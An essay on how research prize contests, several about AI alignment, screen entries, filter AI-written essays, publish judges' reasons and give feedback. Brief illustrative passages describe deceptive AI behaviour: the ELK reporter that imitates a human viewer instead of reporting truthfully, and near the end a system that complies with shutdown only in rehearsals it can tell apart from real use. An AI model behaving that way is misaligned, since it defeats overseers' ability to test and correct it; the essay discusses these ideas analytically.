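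The posting dates may be one reason. The entry on violence against women had been on the forum for three months when Open Philanthropy announced the results. The sickle cell entry had been there for only 23 days, and Open Philanthropy had posted it from its own account for an anonymous author. Readers had less time to find it and no familiar name to draw them to it. A good essay by an unknown author who finishes close to the deadline has the same disadvantages.

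The forecasts don't provide much independent evidence about quality. Manifold advised its traders to consider what other people thought Open Philanthropy would like, and the Manifold commenter suspected that much of the information in the bets came from forum votes. *Forum ranking system prototype* (Young and Nankivell, 2022) presented a ranking from these markets four days before the result. The ranking included neither of the two surprise winners, though it was incomplete. A reader noticed that the forecasts roughly followed the votes.

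One entrant, who had written about tuberculosis, saw how closely the prizes matched the votes and asked whether popularity had affected the judging. The organiser replied that "blind, independent review" had dominated. His answer is consistent with the match, because voters and judges may have liked the same essays. But a judge who used the forum could have seen an essay's author and votes before scoring it, so removing names from the judges' copies would not have made the review fully blind.

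### Reading every entry

A promise to read every entry can mean very different amounts of reading. Under Open Philanthropy's 2023 rules, only one reader might have scored the argument of an essay that didn't reach the final, while another checked only that it was eligible.

The EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which paid for critiques of effective altruism in 2022, received 341 entries, more than its organisers expected. They disqualified about 45, mostly because they were written too early, and chose about 60 finalists. The panel cast nearly 800 votes, or about 2.3 per entry. Every entry received at least two, and the winners of the larger prizes received at least four. The organisers said that not every panellist had read every piece, or even every winner, and that some honourable mentions were based on only two scores. Two panellists gave more than a quarter of all scores.

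FQxI, a foundation that supports research on basic questions in physics, held a 2025 essay competition on how science could be different. It promised that at least two expert readers would rate every eligible essay. FQxI members could also rate essays, and each author had to rate three assigned essays to be eligible for the final. An essay could reach the final through high scores or a recommendation from the expert readers, and a separate panel then chose the winners.

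| Contest | How entries reached a full reading or the final | Fewest readers promised or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 | public attention and recommendations | none |
| EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, 2022 | scores from panellists | 2 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | good-faith check, then scores from judges | 1 for the check and 1 for the scores |
| FQxI, 2025 | scores from experts, members and entrants, or expert recommendation | 2 |

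Two readers protect an entrant only if the sponsor combines their opinions sensibly. Suppose each reader wrongly rejects a good essay with probability *q*, independently of the other. If either reader can send the essay forward, the contest loses it with probability

*q*²

and if both must approve, with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)²

If each reader independently has a probability *q* = 0.2 of rejecting a good essay, one reader will reject about 20 in 100. With two readers, about 4 are rejected if one approval is enough, and 36 if the essay needs both. A sponsor that adds a second reader and requires both approvals therefore loses nearly twice as many good essays. Requiring only one approval lets more weak essays through, but later judges can still reject those, and they never see the good essays that were rejected earlier.

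In practice, the readers' errors are correlated. Two people from the same office may dislike the same unfamiliar style or miss the same unfamiliar argument, so a second reader helps less than the calculation implies. One from another field would help more.

FQxI requires entrants to rate each other, so the number of readers grows with the number of entries, an advantage over hiring readers. If every author does the assigned reading, each essay gets three extra ratings on average, however many essays are entered. But authors gain by giving their rivals low scores, and FQxI wanted at least two expert assessments of each essay in case of rating fraud.

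### The Manifund Essay Prize

AI has made it harder to keep a promise to read every entry, because anyone can now produce a passable essay in minutes. An entrant with a 1 in 50 chance of winning $500 can expect $10 on average, which is poor pay for a day's writing but good pay for ten minutes with a chatbot. AI doesn't reduce the judge's work as much, since a judge may have to read several pages to discover that a fluent essay has no substance.

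Austin (2026), who runs Manifund, announced the *Manifund Essay Prize* on 20 April 2026 with Inkhaven, a residency for bloggers. Manifund is a website that matches donors with charitable projects, many of them in AI safety. The contest asked how to direct the large sums that staff at AI companies might soon give away, how to build an AI safety community in San Francisco, and how to make forecasting useful for decisions. Each question had a $500 prize and a bonus such as $1,000 to donate through the site.

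Entrants had until midnight on 24 April to submit up to two essays of at least 500 words, written that month. Austin allowed entrants to use AI if they disclosed it. He would judge the essays himself, perhaps with help, and announce the winners the next day. He linked to essays he admired but published no judging criteria, and the terms did not mention any quality test that entries had to pass to be listed publicly.

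One entrant submitted an essay arguing that funders overlook capable independent researchers who lack the usual credentials, and proposing that scouts find these people and funders judge them on their work. The entrant had used AI only for polish and disclosed this. The essay appeared on the public list on 24 April but was gone the next morning. The entrant believed that every other essay was still there, and pointed out that the missing one directly challenged how the funding system selects people. The entrant emailed Austin on 25 April and again on 1 May, got no reply, and then asked on the Effective Altruism Forum which rule the essay had broken.

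Austin replied under that post that Manifund had received entries it considered low-quality AI writing, so it had changed the public list to show only essays above a certain standard. The filter was correlated with AI use but did not strictly depend on it. He estimated that Manifund had hidden about half the entries, rather than just one.

The entrant answered that the rules had not described this standard, so people who disclosed their AI use could not have known how good an essay had to be. The entrant asked Austin to read the essay and to explain why if he still thought it fell short, but did not claim that it deserved to win. Austin declined to give feedback on work that was mainly AI-generated or to answer AI-generated comments. Pangram, an AI-text detector, had flagged the entrant's whole reply. Austin offered to answer questions that the entrant wrote in their own words.

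The two accounts conflict over how many essays disappeared, but neither person is necessarily lying. An outsider can notice that an essay is missing only if they saw it on the list earlier, and the entrant presumably watched one essay more closely than the others. Austin was better placed to know the number, although "about half" is still an estimate.

There is little sign that he hid the essay because it criticised funders, since other critical essays were among the winners. Manifund's results post, *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, honoured one that expressed concern about elitism in AI safety funding. Another winner argued that the most talented creative people don't usually find support from large, impersonal funds.

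The entrant's complaint about the rules is stronger. Although any contest may reject weak essays and a sponsor can't list every reason in advance, Manifund showed or hid entries on its public list according to its view of their quality, without telling entrants that it would. Austin's answer did not make clear whether a hidden essay could still win. In announcing the results, Manifund described the visible entries as "all the non-slop ones" (slop is slang for careless AI-made content). Anyone who had seen an essay on the list and later found it missing could then work out what the organisers thought of it, though its author had received no message.

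Austin also used his discretion generously. He had planned three winners but named twelve, including one whose essay arrived well after the deadline. He wrote that he would have considered that essay for a higher prize if it had been on time. Rewarding a good late essay is fine in a small contest, but the late entrant benefited from a flexible rule, while the entrant who had met the deadline lost a place on the list under an unpublished standard.

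### Screening out AI writing

Open Philanthropy took a stricter line before AI-written entries became common. In its 2022 and 2023 contests, an essay generated by AI did not count as a good-faith entry. This rule clearly didn't cover using a spelling checker, and most people would agree that it covered an essay written from a single prompt. A disputed case is an entrant who supplies the argument and has a chatbot write the sentences. Judges of conceptual entries want the argument, so a ban on AI writing may exclude entries they would value, especially from people writing in a second language.

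A sponsor also needs some way to enforce a ban. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on text that AI models had written in the styles of 99 authors after seeing samples of their work. Pangram missed 10.1% of these passages and GPTZero missed 10.8%. If a verdict of "mixed" counts as a detection, the figures fall to 6.1% and 8.8%. Those error rates are low enough for detectors to cut a judge's workload considerably. But Epoch AI tried only one way of evading the detectors, and a determined entrant could try several and submit whichever version passed.

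Detectors are even less useful when the rules allow AI use that entrants disclose. A positive result then doesn't show that an entrant broke the rules or that the essay is bad. If judges treat disclosed AI use as a warning sign, honest entrants do worse than those who hide it and avoid detection. A sponsor could reduce this problem by having judges score the essays before they see the disclosures and apply the same published standard to every essay.

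Manifund now uses Pangram to flag proposals on its funding site and make some of them less visible. In a forum comment, Austin called this very helpful because of the number of poor AI-written proposals, and disclosed that he had recently invested $10,000 in Pangram. He also described a Chinese-speaking student whose AI-written proposal had put him off. He gave the student a small grant after they talked further, which would not have happened if a filter had rejected the proposal with no human follow-up.

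His experience suggests that a detector is more useful for sorting entries than for rejecting them. A judge could read the unflagged essays first, then give each flagged one a few minutes and ask its author a question about the argument. Limiting the number of entries also helps, without adding work for the judges. Austin allowed two per person or team, and Open Philanthropy allowed three in the Cause Exploration Prizes. These limits stop an ordinary entrant from sending in twenty variations, though not someone who uses false names.

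### Promised and actual decision dates

The table compares three contests. Only Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest was an alignment prize.

| Contest | Entries closed | Promised date | Public result | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause Exploration Prizes | 11 August 2022 | by 9 September 2022 | 9 September 2022 | 29 days |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 31 May 2023 | selection by about 31 August; public result by the end of September | 30 September 2023 | 122 days |
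| Manifund Essay Prize | 24 April 2026 | 25 April 2026 | between 28 April and 10 May 2026 | 4 to 16 days |

The contest with the shortest planned wait was the only one that clearly missed its date. Austin had given himself one day to judge the essays, although he had set no upper limit on length and welcomed pieces of more than 5,000 words. He chose the date to coincide with a fair at Inkhaven, before he could know how many essays would arrive or how many would be AI-written. On 27 April a reader asked whether the results were out, and the next day another asked why they weren't. Austin replied "soon!" to the second within an hour. He was writing up feedback on the winners. The delay was useful because the results included comments on all twelve essays.

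Open Philanthropy met a much harder target in the Cause Exploration Prizes, judging more than 150 essays in 29 days. Its *Rules & FAQs* capped each essay at 5,000 words, excluding footnotes and references, which limited how much the judges had to read. The rules also committed Open Philanthropy to a date for awards and a reply to everyone who entered.

The 2023 contest took four times as long, even with fewer essays, but it doesn't appear to have been late. Open Philanthropy had allowed three months for judging from the start. It later added a note to the post that first promised the contest (Open Philanthropy, 2022), confirming that it had chosen and notified the winners and would announce them by the end of September. It announced them on the last day of that month.

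Whether four months is too long depends on what the entrant needs the result for. Ines, the schoolteacher, can probably wait for a verdict on an essay she has already published. A researcher counting on a $50,000 prize to pay for the next six months of work may have to take another job before the result arrives. A contest that hopes to draw people into alignment research will have entrants like this, and they can plan around a late date if they know it in advance.

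The Future Fund gave entrants no such date and did not promise to read every essay. It said its prizes would stay open until 23 December 2022 and that it would notify winners in a future blog post.

FQxI gave the most detailed timetable. After it extended the entry deadline to 29 October 2025, entrants knew that ratings would close on 1 December, the expert judges would work from 2 December to 9 January, and the winners would be public by 23 January 2026. The wait was nearly three months, but entrants could always tell which stage of judging their essays should be at.

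### Silence and its remedies

Delay and silence need different remedies. Organisers can reduce lateness by adding judges, asking for shorter essays or promising a later date. Entrants may hear nothing even when a contest runs on time, as happened to most entrants in 2023, but a message is usually enough to fix this. The Manifund entrant complained mainly about silence. Austin answered a stranger's public question about the results within an hour on 28 April, while the entrant's email of 25 April went unanswered. The entrant got an explanation only by complaining in public, which works as an informal appeal for people willing to do it.

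The most basic remedy is an automatic acknowledgement. Under Open Philanthropy's 2023 rules, entries were not acknowledged, and proof of sending an entry did not count as proof that it had arrived. If Ines's upload had failed, she could not have told that apart from coming seventh. Most web forms can send a receipt automatically, and the lack of one would have given her a chance to upload the essay again before the deadline. FQxI went further by confirming that an essay was eligible and posting it on its website.

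Confirmation that an essay was received doesn't show that anyone read it. One entrant in the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest attached a note about two typing errors on an effective altruism website. Somebody later corrected only one of them, and the entrant concluded that perhaps nobody had read the entry. The test was ingenious but weak, because a judge can read an essay carefully without asking a colleague to fix a website. The organisers said that every entry had received at least two votes, but they did not plan to contact people who won nothing, so the entrant had no personal confirmation of this. The organisers already had the numbers they needed to send a line such as "two panellists scored your entry", which would have addressed the worry directly.

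A published decision date also helps entrants interpret silence. Because Open Philanthropy planned to email likely winners soon after 31 August, Ines could have guessed by mid-September 2023 that she had lost, though she couldn't have been sure. Anyone who saw the note confirming that the winners had been told could be sure of their result. That note was in effect the rejection letter for 129 entries, but it was on a web page that entrants had to find for themselves. Emailing them would have taken little more work.

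Open Philanthropy handled this better in the Cause Exploration Prizes. It promised everyone a reply, offered $200 for every good-faith entry, and planned to start emailing the recipients the week after the results. The email would show them that their entry had arrived and passed screening. Even without the money, that would have spared entrants the kind of guesswork that the typing errors involved.

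A sponsor that misses a date should tell entrants before they ask and give a new date it can keep, since missing a second one would be worse. The reply "Soon!" was honest and quick, but it left readers to keep checking the page. Austin could have written on 25 April that he had more essays than expected and would need until, say, 8 May. Entrants would have waited just as long, but they would have known the contest was still running.

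Telling authors that their essays were excluded would have helped most in the Manifund case. On 25 April, Manifund could have sent a form email to every author of a hidden essay, explaining that it was showing only entries above a quality standard, that theirs did not meet it, and whether theirs could still win. The entrant might still have objected to the standard, but would have had no reason to think that Manifund had singled out one essay. Austin could have added that he would not discuss individual decisions, which would have saved him time.

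People who send in large numbers of AI-written essays could use such a message to learn what passes, and some would argue with the verdict, perhaps with more AI-written text. But mass submitters would have learned nothing new from an email that gave only the outcome, because the public Manifund list already showed which essays had passed.

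## Publishing the judges' reasons

After telling the winners, the sponsor has to decide how much to tell everyone else. It can publish only the winners' names, or add pages of comment on what the judges thought. Readers can draw different conclusions from each.

| What the sponsor publishes | What a reader can infer | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Winners' names and prizes | the judges preferred these entries | why, and by how much |
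| General caveats | the judges had doubts about some winners | which winners, and which arguments |
| Comments on each winner | what at least one judge valued or doubted | whether the other judges agreed |
| Scores | how close the result was, and which criterion decided it | what in the entry earned the score |
| Dissents | where the judges disagreed, and on what grounds | which judge is right |
| Comments on losing entries | which objections cost an entry a prize | how the judges weighed those objections against its merits |

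Suppose a sponsor publishes that Ines's essay on shutdown scored 8 for changing beliefs and 3 for clarity. Readers would learn that the essay made a good argument in poor prose, but not what the argument was. A judge's comment could identify the argument without revealing that she missed the final by a tenth of a point.

### Six winners and a general caveat

In September 2023, Open Philanthropy published a list of the six winning essays with general caveats. Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in them. Most essays made several claims, and the judges often found some much more convincing than others. Sometimes they liked an essay because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. He also asked researchers not to treat the winners as a guide to the most promising topics.

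The warnings that judges did not accept every claim were honest, but they told readers little. If an essay makes four claims, a judge could accept any of 16 combinations, from none of the claims to all four. The warning rules out only the combination of all four, and only if it applied to that essay.

Chris Leong, a commenter, asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, since the list of winners suggested that it was now less worried about AI. Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy's staff held a range of opinions and that the essays had not moved the judges much. He added that the contest had looked for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's position, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of the risk than the judges.

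Other readers had drawn the same conclusion as Leong. One commented under Open Philanthropy's announcement that they were "really quite upset" because the funder seemed to be losing its sense of urgency at the worst possible time, and wanted Schukraft's clarification moved to the top. Another assumed the impression was accidental but still asked which arguments in each essay had mattered to the judges.

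Shay Ben Moshe followed up by asking whether any essay had changed anyone's mind in the ways the contest was meant to reward. He said it would be useful to know even if none had. Nobody from Open Philanthropy answered him in the thread.

Open Philanthropy could have given a partial answer with little work by updating the range of its judges' estimates, which it had published before the contest. A commenter asked for this. An update would not have revealed every change in the judges' views, because two judges could move in opposite directions and leave the range unchanged, but it would have addressed the fear that the whole panel had become less worried.

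Mowshowitz wanted to know how anyone could use the results. He could not tell which points the judges had found useful, which had only clarified a disagreement, and which they had mostly rejected. Entrants and judges had both worked hard, but he expected the opportunity to go to waste.

### What readers could not work out

One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an essay on interest rates. They argued that people who expect AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. Rates had not risen, so markets apparently did not expect such AI within 30 years. Anyone who trusts markets to use the available information should therefore doubt that such AI is close.

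Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal when the essay first appeared and could not see why the judges rated it so highly. Daniel Eth was also surprised, because he thought it was already obvious that markets did not expect AGI. If they had, he thought, AI companies' shares would have cost far more. Matthew Barnett saw value in testing an obvious belief against a precise prediction, but he doubted the prediction because investors who feared missing out on the gains from AI might save more, which would push interest rates down.

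The judges may have valued the essay as a measurement of what markets expect, as evidence that AGI is far off, or as a clear statement of an argument they rejected. Depending on the reason, someone who wanted to build on the essay might improve the measurement, study how well markets foresee new technologies, or write a better rebuttal. A one-sentence explanation from one judge would have helped them choose.

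The other first prize raised a similar problem. Quintin Pope wrote about the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities could suddenly leap ahead of the methods that keep it safe. People who expect this often cite the rapid rise of humans as a precedent. By Pope's account, his essay first argues that the human leap had causes that don't apply to AI, and then that people could manage two other ways AI might improve suddenly. The second argument gives a reason for reassurance, but the first only removes a reason for worry, so a judge who had never relied on the human precedent could admire it without becoming any less worried.

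A commenter, Max H, thought Pope had attacked a weaker version of the idea than its supporters hold, which Pope disputed. Max H suggested that Open Philanthropy mention any rebuttals of the winning essays that the judges had found compelling. Mowshowitz set up prediction markets on whether reviewing each winner would be a good use of his time, and wrote *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* because Pope's essay had won first prize. He did not plan to review the remaining four winners unless the response was unexpectedly useful to people.

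With Alex Bates's essay, which won $25,000, readers disagreed about the arithmetic. Bates combined survey forecasts into an estimate of AI risk by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the odds of *n* forecasters together and taking the *n*th root. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1, so the geometric mean is

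√(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.10

which corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

The choice of average can therefore account for much of the reassurance. Zach Stein-Perlman thought Bates should have used the ordinary average, which would have made his headline figure 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean because it has performed better at predicting complex events. He thought Bates's main error was treating forecasts of the different stages of a catastrophe as independent, instead of working out each forecaster's overall estimate and then combining those estimates. Readers could not tell whether the judges had missed these possible faults or had noticed them and valued the essay for something else.

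Stein-Perlman had looked briefly at three or four of the winning essays and thought they used hopeless methods or offered very weak evidence. He also worried that people would defer to Open Philanthropy and put the essays on reading lists despite the caveats. Another commenter replied that this would be the fault of a community that defers too much. Stein-Perlman answered that contest results are normally evidence about what deserves attention, and that he was giving a reason to discount them in this case.

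He was right that some deference is reasonable, because the judges had presumably read the essays more closely than most readers would. Comments would have let people defer to the judges on particular arguments and make up their own minds about the rest.

Open Philanthropy explained another award in the same announcement a little more fully. Outside the contest, it paid $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, and called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It did not say which result it found so challenging. It did disclose that it had not funded the tournament but had later recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute.

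### Signed comments

Thane Ruthenis appears in the results of three other contests, which all published more than names and caveats. AI Alignment Awards gave Ruthenis $11,000 for work on how an AI system learns the wrong goal. A system may learn to pursue something that usually leads to the intended goal, instead of the goal itself, much as evolution gave people love for their children rather than a desire to spread their genes. John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that "the proposal itself isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes," but he praised the entry for an unusually strong grasp of the problem.

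A researcher who reads that comment knows to study the entry for its account of the problem rather than spend six months trying to make the proposal work, as the size of the prize alone might have suggested. The comment also shows how the judges interpreted their task, since they were willing to pay a large prize for understanding the problem, even without a promising solution.

Nate Soares explained how to use another winning entry, Maximilian Snyder's proof that an agent can satisfy two attractive conditions for accepting shutdown only if it has circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Soares suggested asking which of the conditions any proposed solution to the shutdown problem gives up, and why. Similarly, Wentworth restated the main idea of Paul de Font-Reaulx's entry in standard technical language and pointed to earlier papers on the subject.

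But each winner got a comment from only one judge, so readers could not tell whether the other judges agreed. They also could not tell why Elliott Thornley won $16,000 and Snyder $11,000, even though Soares praised both.

A 2024 contest on whether AI could help with philosophy and wise decisions went further. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* presents the 14 winners, who were chosen from 90 entries and shared $25,000, with comments on each from up to three named judges. The organisers included criticism because they wanted to draw attention to the ideas and show what makes such work valuable.

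Ruthenis won $6,000 for an essay proposing definitions of philosophy and wisdom. One judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, found many interesting ideas in it but thought it often stated its claims without arguing for them. Because a top prize would draw attention to the essay, she warned people to read it critically. Bradford Saad, a philosopher, repeated the warning and added that academics unfamiliar with the online writing Ruthenis drew on could easily overestimate the essay's originality. These comments address Stein-Perlman's worry directly, since they help readers decide how far to trust an essay that the judges have just made more prominent.

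The judges also disagreed in public about the top winner. Rudolf Laine had linked wisdom to "amortised optimisation", or applying solutions built up from past experience instead of searching for a new one each time. Saad was persuaded that this explains much of the difference between wisdom and intelligence. David Manley, another philosopher, replied that following an inherited practice can be wise or superstitious, depending on whether one has reasoned carefully about when to trust it. He told readers to read one of the runners-up, which argued against making AI "wise", as a counterbalance.

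Saad also listed his views before and after he read the entries, as Ben Moshe had asked Open Philanthropy to do. He had become more confident that big theoretical insights about automating philosophy would be extremely hard to find, more optimistic about narrower ones, and more convinced that research on automating wisdom was worth pursuing.

Winners saw the judges' comments before publication and could revise their essays. Laine split his into three parts, and Chris Leong, who won $4,000, put less emphasis on the approach to training he had originally favoured. But the comments mostly concern the original versions, so readers may look for a fault the author has already fixed. AI Impacts added editor's notes in several places to explain what had changed.

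### Publishing objections to losing ideas

The Alignment Research Center addressed many losing entries without writing about each one. It gave only names and amounts in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, but promised that after the deadline it would publish summaries of the proposals and the counterexamples to them. It did so in *ELK prize results*, which grouped about 90% of the 197 proposals into families and gave the objections to each.

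The center used "predictor" for the model that predicts the camera footage and "reporter" for the program that answers questions about the scene. One family of proposals was meant to detect a reporter that only imitated a human viewer. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera to hide the theft of a diamond, and do it faster on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames and a viewer sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewer then suddenly changes its answer from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", although almost nothing has changed in the room. Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalise such jumps.

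The center's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change, but the new sentence can describe a very different world. An honest reporter's answers would therefore also change sharply, and the penalty would no longer favour honesty. Anyone with a similar proposal could learn from this objection, including people who had never entered.

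Ruthenis was among those who proposed penalising a reporter for using too many parts of the predictor. The center objected that a reporter may sometimes need fewer parts to work out what a human will believe than to work out what is true. It admitted that this objection was close to a counterexample it had published before the contest, which made it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such proposals deserved a prize. Most of the proposals had other features that required a more complicated counterexample. Readers can examine and dispute that ruling, which they could not do if the center had published only a list of names.

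The center also warned that failing to win "isn't a consistent signal" of a proposal's value and that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. It discussed the weaker strategies without naming who had proposed them, so no entrant faced public criticism for a losing idea.

Grouping worked well in this contest because the entrants had converged on similar approaches. Open Philanthropy described its 135 essays as varied, but they addressed only two questions and probably shared some arguments. It could have published the most common arguments with the judges' replies. One reader, Muireall, partly made up for this by recommending three losing essays, two of which had only one comment each.

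### Whether reasons teach and discipline

Most people who take part in peer review, in which experts assess a paper before a journal publishes it, think that publishing the reviewers' reports is useful. In *Survey on open peer review* (2017), about three in five respondents expected this to improve peer review, and almost two in three thought the reports gave readers useful information. One young scientist had learned from published reports how detailed a review should be. Another respondent valued being able to see when an editor had accepted a paper that a reviewer wanted to reject. These are opinions, though, and the paper describes the evidence on whether publication improves the reports as inconclusive.

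Publishing reasons may also discipline judges, because they have to connect their choice to the criteria they announced. Without reasons, entrants may suspect that other criteria decided the result. The entrant who wrote about tuberculosis for Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes believed that the topic met and even exceeded the published criteria. After seeing the list of winners, this entrant wondered whether the judges had used different criteria and asked for at least some general comments on the selection.

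Publishing reasons does less to hold judges to the published criteria if they write those reasons after the vote, because they can then pick whichever criterion fits the essay they liked. They have less opportunity to do this if they write two sentences about each entry when they score it, before they know how the others have voted. The organisers can then publish the sentences about the winners.

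Published comments also help people find errors, including the judges' own. AI Impacts gave a runner-up prize to Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel for a paper on deduction in language models. Manley, a judge, objected that they sometimes defined deduction as reasoning from universal claims to particular ones, and sometimes as reasoning in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. He gave the example "Socrates is human, therefore something is human", which he described as moving from the particular to the universal. "Something is human" is not a universal claim, since it requires only one human. His objection still holds, because the inference is deductive and does not start from a universal claim.

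### Split votes and writing to please

A panel may have no single reason for its choice. Suppose three judges each vote for an essay if they find it original or convincing.

| Judge | Original? | Convincing? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | prize |
| B | no | yes | prize |
| C | no | no | no prize |
| Majority | no | no | prize |

The essay wins by two votes to one, although most judges found it unoriginal and most found it unconvincing. A summary calling the essay "original and convincing" would misrepresent the panel, while reporting the majority view on each criterion would make the prize look absurd. Separate comments from judges A and B would explain the result accurately.

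AI Impacts disclosed in a footnote that the judges agreed more about which four essays were best than about their order, and that it had divided $20,000 among the essays according to the judges' average views. Readers therefore know not to make much of the difference between a $7,000 prize and a $6,000 one.

Future entrants may also use published reasons to flatter the judges. Open Philanthropy's request that researchers not "overanchor" on the winners reflects a similar concern. But withholding reasons does not stop imitation. An entrant who studied the 2023 list could see that five of the six winners were about risk and that the winners were generally sceptical of it. That entrant might conclude that the judges wanted more scepticism. Comments on the essays' reasoning would have given the entrant something better to copy.

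The danger depends on what the judges praise. Saad wrote that he would generally like researchers in the area to be more cautious about their claims, and an entrant who tries to please him on this will probably write a better essay. But if a judge praises an essay for its conclusion, entrants have a reason to argue for that conclusion even if they don't believe it. The problem is smaller if the contest won't run again.

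Public criticism can also embarrass entrants. AI Impacts limited the harm by commenting only on winners, who had a prize as compensation and a chance to revise. Some journals follow a similar rule. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) contrasts *Collabra: Psychology*, which publishes review histories only for papers it accepts, with *Meta-Psychology*, which publishes every part of the process as it happens. A contest could follow *Meta-Psychology* if entrants agreed when they entered, but some people would probably stay away.

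### Evidence from journals

Judges may refuse to serve, or write less candidly, if the public will read their comments. The best evidence comes from journals. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied a trial in which five Elsevier journals published referees' reports alongside accepted articles. The trial ran from November 2014 to 2017, though one journal started in 2012. Referees who agreed to review could not opt out of publication, but they could choose whether to reveal their names.

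The researchers analysed 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from before and during the trial. The share of invited referees who agreed to review fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but it had been declining over time at these journals, and it also fell at five similar journals outside the trial. After adjusting for the trend and for differences between journals and referees, the researchers found no significant effect of publication on willingness to review. Average review time rose from 28.2 to 30.4 days, but this change was not significant after similar adjustments. They also found no significant overall effect on how often referees recommended acceptance or rejection.

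A modest effect remains possible. For female professors, the reference group in the statistical model, the margin of error ranges from a fall of about 15% to a rise of about 13% in the odds of accepting an invitation. A 15% fall would lower an acceptance rate of 36% to about 32%. An editor with thousands of potential referees could cope with that more easily than a prize organiser who needs four judges with rare expertise.

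Bravo and colleagues also did not measure whether the reports were any good. They used software that estimates tone from a list of about 2,900 words common in product reviews. It can detect that a report has become friendlier, but not that a referee has left out the most important objection.

An experiment at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, came closer to measuring quality. *Effect on peer review* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) describes the trial, which included 471 reviewers and 541 authors. Reviewers of randomly chosen papers learned that their signed reports might appear online. According to *Open peer review* (2011), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, telling them this had no important effect on the quality of their reviews. However, it may have reduced the number of willing reviewers and increased the time they took. The *BMJ* still favoured openness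 on ethical grounds.

The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for their different results is that the *BMJ* reviewers had to sign their reports. Only 8.1% of the Elsevier referees, who had a choice, revealed their names, and those who did tended to have written more positive reviews. Signing may also affect what reviewers write. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which signed reviews were more courteous, and a survey of 12 reviewers and six authors in software engineering. Most respondents said that without anonymity they would be more likely to write "bland and cautious" reviews, avoiding questions of novelty and concentrating on technical points. That survey is tiny, but the effect would be especially damaging in a contest for conceptual entries, where the judges' job is often to assess novelty.

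Journal referees usually assess one paper against a standard, while prize judges compare entries competing for the same money, so praise for one winner can read as criticism of a rival. The judges may also work for a foundation that later considers grant applications from the entrants. Prize judges might therefore have more reason than referees to be guarded.

A sponsor can publish comments without publishing names. Open Philanthropy could have kept its panel anonymous but given each judge the same label throughout, such as "Judge A" or "Judge B", so that readers could see whether one person disliked every essay about markets. Readers could not weigh an anonymous judge's expertise, as they can with Wentworth's comments, and someone who knew the staff well might recognise a judge's writing style. An organiser could reduce that risk by paraphrasing the comments and asking each judge to check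 the result.

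## Written feedback for entries that do not win

The day after Open Philanthropy named the six winners of its 2023 contest, Geoffrey Miller commented under Schukraft's announcement to ask what the judges had thought of his losing essay. He had argued that a moral backlash against the AI industry would slow progress towards AGI. He was still refining the argument and said any feedback would be useful, even by private email. Nobody from Open Philanthropy replied in the thread. Someone may have emailed him, but other entrants could not have learned from a private reply.

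Miller was better off than most losing entrants, because readers had discussed his essay. It has 22 comments on the forum's page for the Open Philanthropy contest, while five essays listed near it have one or none. Long, serious entries are hard to comment on. One reader of the entries for the first AI Alignment Prize regretted commenting so little, because each entry seemed to need a solid block of time. Readers also have more reason to study the winners. After Mowshowitz and colleagues announced the second-round results, somebody posted section-by-section notes on the winning 67-page paper and queried a symbol in a footnote. One author promised to update the draft.

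But only the judges could tell Miller whether his essay had changed their beliefs, which was the contest's main criterion.

At the Future Fund, Beckstead and colleagues told entrants in advance that they would not explain individual decisions. This is unhelpful to entrants who want comments, but they can at least find out before starting work. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms's corrigibility prizes require no application, so nobody receives a rejection or waits for an explanation.

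### Scores, stock reasons and comments

A sponsor that wants to give Ines feedback on her essay could start with her score. If she got 5.7 and the lowest-scoring finalist got 5.8, she has a good reason to enter again. If she got 2, she may prefer to write about something else. But she can't tell from the score what to change.

A stock reason is a sentence that judges attach to many entries, such as "the main argument was already familiar to us". A judge can pick one from a list in seconds, and this one would stop Ines from spending another month polishing her prose. But the sentence should contain an actual reason. Harms, who also gives grants, recalled in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026) that he usually answered applicants with "I'll keep your application in mind." That reply is polite, but it contains no reason that an applicant could act on.

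Written comments refer to something in the entry itself, and their quality varies much more. Suppose Ines argues that an AI system would let people switch it off. She says its trainers can rehearse shutdowns thousands of times and reward it for complying, and that a system that complied in every rehearsal would comply in real use.

An example of a useless comment is "Thoughtful and clearly written, with some interesting points, but not quite as strong as the winning essays." It would fit almost any of the 129 losing entries, and Ines couldn't use it to revise a single sentence.

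A useful comment would be: "You conclude that the system will comply in real use because it complied in every rehearsal. A system that could tell the two apart might comply only in rehearsals. You need to argue that it couldn't tell them apart, or that it would behave the same way if it could. This is the main reason I gave the essay a low score." Ines would then know where the fault is, how she might repair it and that it affected the result. She could also disagree, because the judge has given her an argument to examine.

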